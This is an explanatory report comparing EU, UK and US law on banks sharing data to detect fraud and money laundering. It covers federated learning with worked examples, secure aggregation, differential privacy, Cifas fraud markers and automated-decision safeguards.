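The EU's new anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the Dutch central bank's page *European AML/CFT framework*. During the negotiations, the member states wanted each country to decide whether to permit such data sharing. The European Parliament refused because it wanted uniform rules, and the Commission feared that financial firms would move to the most permissive country. Only the Netherlands insisted on the national option, as the Dutch finance minister told parliament in answers published as *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024).

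The result was Article 75, headed *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing*. The Dutch government compared it with its own bill in *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*.

| | Dutch bill | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | All institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, across sectors and borders |
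| Whose data | All customers, except for private payments under €100 | Customers associated with a higher risk, or about whom the institution needs more information to decide whether they are |
| Which data | Transactions, but not reports of unusual ones | Identity, owners, transactions, risk analyses and, if the financial intelligence unit agrees, reported suspicions |
| Check before the start | No formal role for supervisors | Supervisors verify the safeguards and the data protection impact assessment, where relevant with the data protection authority |
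| Use of the results | Each bank makes its own assessment | Each institution makes its own assessment, and may share AI-generated information only with adequate human oversight |

The restriction in the second row ruled out TMNL's method. Joint monitoring is most useful for finding customers who look harmless at each bank separately, but Article 75 lets banks share data only about customers who already give some reason for concern. The category of customers about whom a bank needs more information leaves some room for interpretation. A bank might argue that it cannot assess a company's risk without knowing what happens to the company's payments at other banks. But if it made that argument about every customer, Article 75 would no longer limit whose data it could share.

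The minister told parliament in April 2024 that TMNL could continue if it met all the new requirements. In July the banks decided to wind it down because they considered its model incompatible with the regulation, and said they would explore one that complied (O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The financial intelligence unit considered this "premature" (O'Donoghue (2024), in *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). Its objection was reasonable, since the regulation would not apply for another three years, but the banks had little reason to keep investing in a system they would have to rebuild.

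The Dutch bill became law in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLR* describes it as a ban on cash payments of €3,000 or more in the goods trade.

### Automated decisions under Article 76

Article 76 allows banks to use automated systems and AI in anti-money-laundering decisions under three conditions. The systems may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks and monitoring under the regulation, which probably excludes typing rhythm recorded for fraud detection. Any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, refuse a one-off transaction or change how closely the bank checks someone must involve meaningful human intervention. The customer must also be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

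Article 76 gives customers a broader right to an explanation than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, a bank can weaken a customer's claim by having an analyst close the account. Article 76 covers decisions that result from a process involving AI and requires a human to take part in the most serious ones, so the analyst's involvement does not remove the right. There is an important exception for confidential reports to the financial intelligence unit. Many people whose accounts a bank closes on suspicion of money laundering will be the subject of such a report, and they may learn very little.

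### What carries over to fraud

Banks may not use data processed under the regulation commercially or for any purpose incompatible with preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Fraud is connected to this purpose because criminals launder the proceeds, and Article 75 partnerships may also combat the underlying offences, so a warning about a mule account is a compatible use. Using the shared records to train a fraud-detection model for everyday payments is much harder to justify. Bankers in Luxembourg would like a partnership to cover both, according to *Workshop on AMLR Article 75*, a report by their association, ABBL. For payment fraud, EU legislators have instead chosen the suspicion-based warnings of the planned Payment Services Regulation.

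The Dutch authority's arguments are somewhat weaker for fraud. About 20 in every million EU credit transfers were fraudulent in 2024, over ten times the Dutch figure for suspicious payments. Fraud detection also protects identifiable victims, many of whom would want their bank to know what other banks know. But a pool of all payments would still be almost entirely legitimate, and a person whom several banks exclude on suspicion of fraud is no better off than one excluded on suspicion of money laundering.

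### One round of federated learning

Federated learning tries to gain some of the benefits of pooling without a central database. Suppose two banks want to train a fraud-detection model with only two features: whether the payee is new, and whether the receiving account usually passes money on within minutes. Each feature has a weight, a number that determines how much it raises the fraud score. A coordinator, which could be a company set up by the banks, runs each round of training:

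1. The coordinator sends both banks the current weights.
2. Each bank trains the model on its own labelled payments, which changes the weights slightly.
3. Each bank sends back only these changes, called the model update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more influence to the bank with more payments, and adds the result to the current weights.

| | New payee | Money passed on within minutes |
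|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Bank A's update (300,000 payments) | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Bank B's update (100,000 payments) | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| New weights | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Bank A provides three-quarters of the payments, so the average for the first feature is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.06. The banks repeat the round until the model stops improving. Real models have thousands or millions of weights, but the procedure is the same.

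Bank A's model now reflects something about the frauds at bank B, although bank A has seen none of bank B's records. But when bank A scores a payment, it still has only its own data on that payment. In the opening example, all four banks could use federated learning to learn what a mule account typically looks like. It would not show any of them that the money from A ended up at C and D, which TMNL's central database was meant to do.

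Banks would need other techniques for that. The Dutch research institute TNO recommends considering multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. TNO's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents it as feasible in practice and contrasts it with TMNL's central collection. Banks could use it, for example, to count how many of their customers had paid the same account. But they would still have to decide whose payments to include, and Article 75 limits that choice even if the inputs stay hidden.

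### Secure aggregation

Panth and Nigam (2026) warn in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* that a curious coordinator may be able to reconstruct transaction values, merchants and cardholders' locations from model updates. Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing any single update.

In the example, each bank's weighted contribution to the first feature is 0.03. The banks secretly agree on a random number, 7.31. Bank A adds it and sends 7.34, while bank B subtracts it and sends −7.28. The coordinator can't work out either bank's contribution from these numbers, but their sum is 0.06, the correct average. Real systems use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random.

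This does not protect two banks from each other, because bank A can subtract its own contribution from the result to work out bank B's. In a larger group, all the banks but one can recover the remaining bank's update if they cooperate. Panth and Nigam recommend groups of 20, reshuffled every round, so an attacker would need to control the other 19 banks in the target's group that round.

Splitting 1,000 banks into groups of 20 also reduces the work, because only 9,500 pairs of banks have to agree on a secret instead of 499,500. Panth and Nigam estimate that their method would take 12.4 seconds per round with 1,000 participants, compared with 85.2 seconds for an established protocol from Google. They measured only ten simulated banks and calculated the times for larger numbers assuming ideal network conditions.

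If a bank loses its connection after the others have added their random numbers, the numbers no longer cancel out. Panth and Nigam solve this by having the remaining banks reveal only the secrets they shared with the missing one. Harmful updates are a harder problem, because the coordinator cannot see individual updates. Their method adds a check that detects corrupted or inconsistent updates, but they acknowledge that a dishonest bank could still send a well-formed update designed to damage the model. An update from a careless bank that labels suspicions as confirmed frauds would also pass the check.

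### Differential privacy and epsilon

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but someone might still learn about a customer from the average or the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. The usual definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A randomised training procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

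Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, including one person's records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. The probability can rise by about 11% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which guarantees very little. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker version that allows a small additional probability, δ, beyond this limit.

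To achieve differential privacy, a bank first limits how much any one person can influence an update, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Some systems protect single payments rather than all of a customer's records, and a customer may have hundreds of payments. If a bank guarantees ε = 0.1 for each payment, the guarantee for a customer with 100 payments can be as weak as ε = 10. Customers and regulators should therefore ask whether epsilon applies to a payment or a customer, as well as how large it is.

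Noise is a particular problem in fraud detection because fraud is rare. The worked example has only 500 frauds per million payments, and a new type of fraud may account for ten of them. Differential privacy is designed to hide the influence of a few people, but the model needs those ten cases to learn the new type. Including more banks would help because they provide more examples, and the same epsilon then requires less noise in the average.

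### What the experiments found

Panth and Nigam tested their method on 284,807 real card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They divided this single dataset among ten simulated banks. The shared model caught 91.2% of the frauds in the test data, while the models that the simulated banks trained alone caught an average of 68%.

The gain is large, but it amounts to only about 23 cases, because the test set contained one-fifth of the payments and about 98 frauds. The researchers gave the simulated banks different mixes of payment amounts, so that a fraud pattern common at one could be missing at another. This is partly realistic, but it favours collaboration. They do not report how many legitimate payments the models flagged, so it is unclear whether the shared model was more accurate or just flagged more payments. They also did not use differential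 privacy, so it is unclear how much the added noise would reduce the model's performance.

In September 2025, Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, reported a trial with 13 banks. It trained a federated model on ten million artificial transactions and found it twice as effective at detecting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The trial was closer to a real collaboration because actual banks took part, but its data was artificial, and a model may detect simulated frauds more easily than real ones.

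The same caution applies to *Project Aurora*, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Its researchers generated synthetic payments, inserted money laundering schemes and tested privacy technologies in four forms of collaboration. They found collaborative analysis more effective than separate monitoring by each institution.

In Project Hertha, which also used simulated payments, the BIS examined what a payment system's operator could contribute. Banks working alone found 44% of illicit accounts, and the operator found 39%. When banks also used the operator's findings, they found 12% more accounts, which would bring their share to about 49%. The improvement was 26% for criminal behaviour that the models had not seen before. Hertha did not use federated learning, but its result is useful because the operator already sees payments between banks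 and needed very few data fields. A bank that wants to know where the €900 went may gain more from the operator's findings than from a shared model.

All four experiments suggest that cooperation improves detection. None ran on live payments at separate banks, so the size of the improvement in practice is unknown. A useful next test would run the shared model alongside the banks' own models for several months, without letting it block payments, and count the extra frauds it detects and the extra false positives.

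### Whether codes and updates are still personal data

Technical papers sometimes assume that data protection law stops applying if names or raw records stay at the bank. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on pseudonymised data in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could link back to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their data.

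The court ruled that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the people concerned, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

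The ruling helps a joint monitoring company less than it first appears to. The banks hold the keys to the codes, so they still need a legal basis for sending the records and must tell customers about the recipient. The company might argue that the records are not personal data in its own hands, but the Dutch authority's 2023 view that the codes remained personal data "in this context" is still persuasive. A long payment history contains exact dates, amounts and counterparties, which can identify someone without a name, and the company's alerts go back to banks that can identify the customer immediately.

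Model updates need a separate analysis at each stage. The GDPR applies in full while each bank trains the model on its own customers' payments. An unmasked update should count as personal data unless the bank has shown that nobody could realistically extract information about a customer from it. A masked update may well not be personal data for the coordinator, who cannot read it. The finished model has to pass the test in the EDPB's opinion on AI models, which requires the likelihood of extracting personal data to be insignificant. A small epsilon would be strong evidence for this, but banks should also try to extract data from the model themselves.

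It is less clear how Article 75 would treat a federated model for detecting money laundering. The article limits the customer information that partners may exchange. An average over millions of payments is arguably not information about any one customer, but the article also requires human oversight of information generated by machine learning. Banks should ask their supervisors about this during the check before a partnership begins.

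### Does the GDPR require consent for sharing?

Technical papers often claim, wrongly, that the GDPR prohibits institutions from transferring personally identifiable information to each other without explicit, ongoing consent. Panth and Nigam make this claim and regard such consent as practically impossible to obtain for routine transaction monitoring. They conclude that pooling is "legally unavailable" and present federated learning as the alternative.

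Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR, and the others can also justify sharing data. Under Article 75 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, banks may exchange data about higher-risk customers without their consent. The planned Payment Services Regulation will oblige banks to share justified suspicions of fraud, and Dutch institutions already check names against each other's registers. The Dutch data protection authority objected to the joint monitoring bill because it covered nearly everyone and its benefits were unproven, not because customers had not consented.

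The claim is closer to the truth for special-category data, such as payments that reveal religion or union membership, but a specific law can replace consent for these too. Article 76 does so where using the data is strictly necessary to combat money laundering. Banks also have no general permission to pool every customer's payments, and a bank relying on legitimate interest would struggle to show that it needs them all.

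The mistake leads engineers to solve the wrong problem. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, expresses the hope that new matching and machine learning methods will let regulators and the industry find hidden risks. These methods can reduce how much data banks expose to each other, which makes it easier to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. But they do not determine how many customers a model may wrongly flag or what happens to those customers afterwards.

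A shared model could make this worse. When banks use different models, a customer whom one bank wrongly rejects as a likely mule may still be able to open an account at another. If all the large banks use the same model, they are likely to make the same mistake about that customer, even though they have shared no records.

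## The United Kingdom: customers wrongly flagged as fraudsters

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Parliament has since loosened parts of that law, and regulators have made banks refund many fraud victims. Both changes affect customers whom a bank wrongly flags as fraudsters. These customers can lose access to other banks as well as their own.

Suppose a student sells a laptop online for £900 and immediately tries to send the money to a landlord. The buyer is a criminal who has tricked someone else into paying the student. The account looks like a mule account to the student's bank, because money arrives from a stranger and starts to leave within minutes. The bank blocks the transfer, freezes the account and later closes it. It also reports the student to Cifas, a not-for-profit organisation whose members share information about fraud.

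### A marker in the Cifas database

Cifas runs the National Fraud Database, whose entries are usually called markers. Cifas members search the database when someone applies for a product and when they review an existing customer. If the student applies to a second bank, that bank will find the marker and may refuse the application. A marker for suspected fraud can stay in the database for six years.

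Published complaints give some idea of the harm. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 2475076*, a man said a marker from Halifax was preventing him from opening an account he needed. In *DRN 3619227*, another Halifax customer said the matter was very distressing and that other lenders had refused her credit. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many markers are wrong.

Many people are at risk of being wrongly flagged. Jadhav's *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (2026) reports a record number of fraud-risk cases and many more money mules. Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes account closures in the hundreds of thousands. If only 1% of those closures were mistakes, at least 2,000 people would have wrongly lost an account.

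Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a bank needs more than an alert before it files a marker. It must meet four conditions:

1. It has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
2. Its evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of the types of case that Cifas defines.
4. It has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud. There are exceptions where it has to provide the product or the person has already had the full benefit of it.

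A fraud score alone can't satisfy the second condition, since most alerts are false. In the student's case, the bank would need to look at the laptop advertisement, the messages with the buyer and the tenancy agreement. It must also be able to retrieve its evidence if someone challenges the marker.

Chambers' *Blacklisted* (2022) sets out an earlier version of the standard, which included a test of whether the bank could confidently report the conduct to the police. The published principles no longer include this test, although it was a useful practical check for fraud staff.

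Members must file everyone who meets the standard, so a bank has little discretion to leave out a teenager who lent out an account once. The principles require proportionality from the member that finds the marker, which should interpret it in light of its own risk appetite and the product concerned. For example, a bank might reasonably refuse the teenager an overdraft but still offer a basic account. The EU plans a firmer rule that would ban banks from rejecting customers solely because of another bank's unassessed warning.

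### How the ombudsman reviews a marker

The student can challenge the marker with the bank that filed it and then ask Cifas to review the complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, can also decide whether the bank acted fairly.

In *DRN 3409900*, the ombudsman considered several applications in the name of a Mr K, which Clydesdale Bank believed were fraudulent. To file the marker, the bank needed more than a suspicion but did not have to prove wrongdoing beyond all reasonable doubt. The ombudsman thought the bank had acted reasonably on the evidence available at the time. But Mr K had since satisfied the ombudsman that he was who he said he was and had not impersonated anyone, so the ombudsman provisionally found that the marker should be removed.

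A bank can therefore be wrong to keep a marker even if it had good reason to file it. The student, for example, may find the messages with the buyer only weeks after the account closes. If the bank treats its original decision as final, it will miss evidence that an ombudsman would consider.

The man who complained about Halifax in *DRN 2475076* had given a wrong answer, which he called an innocent mistake made while answering a series of questions in quick succession. He said Halifax could have avoided the matter by contacting him to clarify. In December 2020 the ombudsman provisionally decided in his favour. A bank that relies on an online form should take the possibility of an innocent mistake seriously, because the form doesn't show whether a customer lied or answered in a hurry.

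Serious harm to a customer is a reason to insist on good evidence for a marker, but it is not enough to have the marker removed if the bank has that evidence. In *DRN 5951161*, the ombudsman acknowledged that markers can have serious consequences but agreed with the investigator that the complaint should fail. The investigator also rejected the argument of the customer who could not get credit, and the ombudsman broadly agreed.

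Customers who win their complaints may still consider the compensation too low. In *DRN 4993723*, a lender agreed to pay the amount an investigator had recommended, but the customer objected that it did not reflect the marker's impact on him. Someone who spent months without a bank account may have missed out on a job or a tenancy, and it is hard to prove afterwards that the marker was the cause.

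The Financial Ombudsman Service received about 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025. Around 20,000 came from people who had authorised a payment to a scammer, and thousands of people complained about Cifas markers. Its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) gives 30,428 fraud and scam complaints for the financial year, down from 35,416. According to *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, the service upheld 30% of complaints across all financial products in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before. This overall rate is a poor guide to how often complaints about markers succeed.

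### Why banks intervene more

More scam victims than people with disputed markers complain to the ombudsman, and scam victims also have stronger financial rights. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required payment firms to refund many victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to a limit initially set at £85,000. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay. It can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, and it may deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable.

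The bank that received the money pays half of the refund, so it has a direct reason to look for accounts that resemble mule accounts, including some, like the student's, that are not.

In the earlier worked example, about 7.4% of alerts were real frauds. If banks let every flagged £900 payment through, refunds would average about £67 per payment, or £33 for each bank, before any deduction. Twenty minutes of an analyst's time probably costs less than that, so banks have a strong incentive to hold the payment even though the customer is usually honest. For a £9,000 payment, each bank's share would average about £333. A bank that wrongly delays a payment or freezes an account usually owes much less, and often nothing unless the customer complains.

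Banks also have more time to investigate. Since 30 October 2024, amended payment regulations have allowed a bank to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. Previously, it had to complete or refuse the payment by the end of the next business day. A bank can use the extra time only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and it is liable for any interest or charges the delay causes.

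The power suits authorised push payment fraud well, because a victim may need a day away from the fraudster to see what is happening. But it does not let the bank hold the student's rent if the bank suspects the student, who is the payer. The bank would then have to rely on other powers, such as those under its contract or anti-money-laundering law.

The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (the UK regulator of financial firms' conduct) introduced in July 2023, more broadly requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The authority's guidance gives scams that succeed because of a firm's inadequate detection systems as an example of such harm. But the student is a retail customer too, and a bank can easily foresee that someone with a frozen account cannot pay rent. A bank that measures only the fraud it prevents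 therefore overlooks harm to wrongly flagged customers, which the duty also requires it to avoid.

### What a flagged customer can demand

The student may learn of the marker only when a second bank refuses an application. Members must say in a privacy notice that they may search and file people's data, but customers usually see this notice when they apply for a product, and it does not show whether a bank has filed a marker against them.

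To find out, the student can ask Cifas and the banks for a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. The student can then ask them to correct or remove anything inaccurate. Data protection law lets a bank withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to hamper crime prevention. That exception fits details of a live investigation much better than a marker the customer already knows about.

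Under newer rules, a bank that closes a payment account must generally give 90 days' notice and a sufficiently specific reason if the contract was made on or after 28 April 2026. The exceptions include suspected serious crime, so the rules may give the least protection to customers whom the bank wrongly suspects of it.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for complaints about personal data, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains. If the bank rejects the complaint, the student can go to the data protection regulator, which was the ICO until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission replaced it with the same role and powers. This route may be slow. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that critics had accused the regulator of "ignoring" thousands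 of complaints and had threatened legal action.

### Crime prevention without a balancing test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and almost all its data protection provisions were in force by November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The two changes that matter most for fraud detection took effect on 5 February 2026.

The first created a seventh legal basis, called recognised legitimate interest. A bank relying on it doesn't have to carry out the balancing test, but can use it only for a closed list of purposes, which includes detecting, investigating or preventing crime. Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026) dates the regulator's final guidance to 23 March 2026.

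In that guidance, *Crime condition*, the ICO confirms that crime includes fraud and scams. The processing must still be a necessary, targeted and proportionate way to achieve its purpose. In one example, an insurer follows industry best practice when it chooses which signs of fraud to look for, and its investigators then review the claims. The guidance has no example of a model trained on every customer's payments, so a bank that used the new basis for such training would still have to prove for itself that the training was necessary.

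Under UK law, a suspicion or allegation of crime counts as criminal offence data, which a bank may use only if it meets an additional condition. The regulator thinks a purpose that meets the crime condition will probably meet one of these additional conditions too. Payments that reveal health or religion also require their own condition, so the new basis alone does not allow a bank to use them.

### Automated decisions with safeguards

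The second change replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, so a bank no longer has to fit most significant automated decisions into one of three exceptions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

The new freedom does not extend to decisions based on special-category data, which remain subject to strict conditions. Nor can a bank combine it with the new legal basis. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, the ICO explains that an organisation cannot rely on recognised legitimate interest for solely automated significant decisions. The combined effect on a bank is as follows:

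| What the bank does | Can it use recognised legitimate interest? | What it must also consider |
|---|---|---|
| Has an analyst properly review an alert before acting on it | Yes, if necessary | Fairness and accuracy |
| Warns another organisation about a suspected fraudster | Yes, if necessary | An additional condition for criminal offence data |
| Reports a suspected crime because the law requires it | It probably does not need to | Legal obligation is the likely basis |
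| Lets software freeze an account without human review | No | Another legal basis, plus the safeguards for automated decisions |

The draft gives an automatic freeze for possible fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant, because it affects the person's finances. If an organisation cannot reliably tell who will suffer serious effects, it should apply the safeguards to everyone, so the safeguards should cover most of a bank's automatic freezes.

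A decision is solely automated unless a person reviews it before it takes effect. If software freezes the student's account at eleven at night and an analyst looks at it the next morning, the freeze was solely automated, even if staff occasionally spot-check such decisions. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, an understanding of the system's limits and access to the relevant data.

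The draft also distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule set by a human, which may not be making a decision. A model that scores the student's behaviour clearly evaluates it, but a fixed rule that blocks every transfer above £500 to a new payee might not. Such a rule could therefore stop more honest customers than a model and still leave them without the new safeguards.

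Where the safeguards apply, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires banks to explain the individual decision, and a general privacy notice is not enough. The bank should state which factors contributed and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. If the second bank's software rejects the student because of a Cifas marker, the student would learn from this explanation where to complain. The student can then give their side, obtain human review and contest the decision.

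The bank must respond without undue delay and within a month, or within three months for complex requests. A month is far too long for someone who cannot access their wages, so a bank should review frozen accounts well before that deadline. It should also track how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions, since frequent reversals suggest a problem with the model.

These details could change. On 13 November 2026, the Information Commission still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

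### The argument over the new rules

Supporters of a looser law argue that firms' caution about the law has helped criminals. Mondaq's *Data protection is not an excuse* summarises advice from before the Act, in which the ICO was already urging firms to share information about scams. Under the new basis, firms no longer have to do the balancing test, so they may be less worried about getting it wrong.

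Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* sets out the benefits of sharing data. Cifas members prevent more than £1 billion in fraud losses a year, which keeps down the price of financial products. Sharing also protects people whose identities criminals misuse, and the database covers several industries because fraudsters operate across them. These are good reasons to have a database, but the assessment includes no figure for mistaken markers to compare with the £1 billion.

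It also shows the value and the weakness of the balancing test. Cifas acknowledges that a record can have a "significant impact" on someone, but concludes that its interests outweigh the "limited competing interests" of the people recorded. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Critics of the Act can point out that a flagged person can at least challenge this reasoning, and *Blacklisted* presents the balancing test as one ground for contesting a marker. If Cifas or its members moved to recognised legitimate interest, a flagged person would lose that ground but could still argue that the marker was inaccurate, unfair or unnecessary.

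Defenders of removing the test can reply that customers lose little, because an organisation that weighs its own interests will usually decide in its own favour. That is a fair criticism of how the test works, but without it, nobody has to write down the harm to innocent people before the processing starts. That record matters more for a marker that lasts six years than for a payment hold that an analyst lifts the next day.

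The dispute over automated decisions is about who has to act, because a bank can now usually go ahead and the customer must object if the result is wrong. This helps a bank that has seconds to stop a payment, but it works badly for customers who don't understand the explanation or are busy trying to borrow rent money. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* warns firms not to treat the change as permission to relax, because they will still need significant legal analysis, documentation and rigorous processes to protect people.

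## The United States: privacy laws with exceptions for fraud prevention

The United States has no general federal law on personal data. Instead, Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and uses. For a bank's fraud team, the main ones are the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on sharing customers' financial data, the Fair Credit Reporting Act on reports that companies sell about people, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on lending. State laws fill some of the gaps. An American bank does not need a legal basis to train a fraud-detection model on its own customers' payments. Most of its duties arise when it shares data with other companies or refuses someone service.

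### Sharing data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 relies on notice and opt-out. eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)*, which implements the Act's privacy rules, requires a bank to tell customers about its privacy practices. Customers can then stop the bank from disclosing their nonpublic personal information to most companies outside its corporate group. Nonpublic personal information includes nearly everything a bank holds on a customer, such as payment histories and data from website cookies.

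Customers can't opt out of disclosures that prevent fraud. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, sets out this exception in *§ 1016.15 Other exceptions to notice and opt out requirements*, which covers disclosures made to prevent "actual or potential fraud". The word "potential" makes the exception very broad, so an American bank can send a fraud-detection company the details of every payment it processes, even though nearly all of them are legitimate. The bank can often also rely on the CFPB's *§ 1016.14 Exceptions to notice and opt out requirements*, which covers disclosures needed to process a transaction the customer requested. By contrast, the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will require a bank to have an objectively justified suspicion before it warns another bank about someone.

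Regulation P lets a company that receives a bank's customer data under the fraud exception use and share the data only to prevent fraud. A vendor may therefore use the data to score payments but may not sell a list of the bank's customers who travel often. This rule resembles purpose limitation, but it sets no deletion date and does not restrict what a bank does with its own records.

### When a fraud score becomes a consumer report

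The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people stronger rights, but only over a "consumer report". A purchased fraud score is a consumer report if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes from a consumer reporting agency, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply such reports to others.
2. It bears on the person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
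3. Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected the information behind it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, including a bank account the person has applied for.

The third condition usually decides whether a score is a consumer report. The Federal Reserve's *Fair Credit Reporting (Regulation V)* likewise describes its scope in terms of a consumer's eligibility for a product or service. If a bank uses a vendor's score to pause a $900 payment, the customer keeps the account, so the score is probably not a consumer report. It probably is one if the bank uses it to decide whether to open an account and the vendor meets the first condition.

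Vendors often try to stay outside the Act by making banks promise to use a score only to detect fraud or verify identity, not to decide eligibility. That promise does little to keep a vendor outside the Act if a high score automatically ends an application, because a vendor that knows this happens can hardly claim it did not expect such use. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed bringing more data brokers under the Act but withdrew the proposal in May 2025, so vendors and banks still have to judge many of these cases themselves.

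A bank that refuses someone even partly because of a consumer report must send them a notice. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report, give its contact details and explain that the agency did not make the decision. The person can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.

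The notice must tell the applicant where the information came from, but it does not have to explain why the bank refused or which part of the information mattered. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, someone in the EU whom a bank refuses automatically can ask how the bank actually used their data. The American right is better in other ways, because the bank must send the notice without being asked, even if an employee made the decision.

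### A fraud flag on a credit application

When someone applies for a loan or credit card, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires the bank to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the bank refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, even if a fraud flag stopped the application.

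Citing the bank's internal standards or a failed score is not specific enough, so telling an applicant "you did not pass our fraud screening" is risky. "We could not verify your address" is much better if it is true. The bank may not disclose that it has reported the applicant to the authorities for suspicious activity, but it can still give the underlying facts.

The duty to give reasons under this Act does not apply when a bank refuses someone an ordinary deposit account, because such an account is not credit. It also generally does not apply when a bank declines a credit-card purchase at the checkout, unless this amounts to closing the account or changing its terms. The Act therefore does not require banks to explain the false positives that customers meet most often.

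The Act also bans discrimination in lending, for example by race, religion or sex. Uddin (2026) argues in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* that a fraud model creates legal risk if it flags some groups more than others, even if group membership is not an input. The paper bases this on a 2022 CFPB circular, but the circular concerned the reasons lenders must give for refusals. In November 2025 the CFPB moved to amend Regulation B to remove claims based only on unequal effects. Banks still may not discriminate deliberately, including by using a substitute for group membership, such as neighbourhood.

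### One declined account, step by step

Suppose a bank buys device data from a vendor. The data include an identifier for each phone and the number of accounts people have recently opened from it at other companies. The bank trains a fraud-detection model on past applications combined with these data.

Someone then applies for a checking account on a second-hand phone whose previous owner had opened nine accounts from it in a week. The model returns a high score, and the bank declines the application.

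| Step | Main law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor collects data from apps and websites | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and state privacy acts | The vendor may not mislead people, and some can ask it to show or delete their data |
| Other banks give the vendor their records | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Customers cannot opt out, but the vendor may use the records only against fraud |
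| The bank trains its model | Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the data are consumer reports | The bank needs a purpose that the Act permits, and the Act does not name model training as one |
| The bank sends the vendor the applicant's device identifier | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | The fraud exception applies |
| The vendor returns the number of accounts | Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the vendor is a consumer reporting agency | The application gives the bank a permitted purpose |
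| The bank declines the account | Fair Credit Reporting Act, on the same condition | The bank must send a notice naming the agency |
| The applicant disputes the record | Fair Credit Reporting Act, on the same condition | The agency must investigate |

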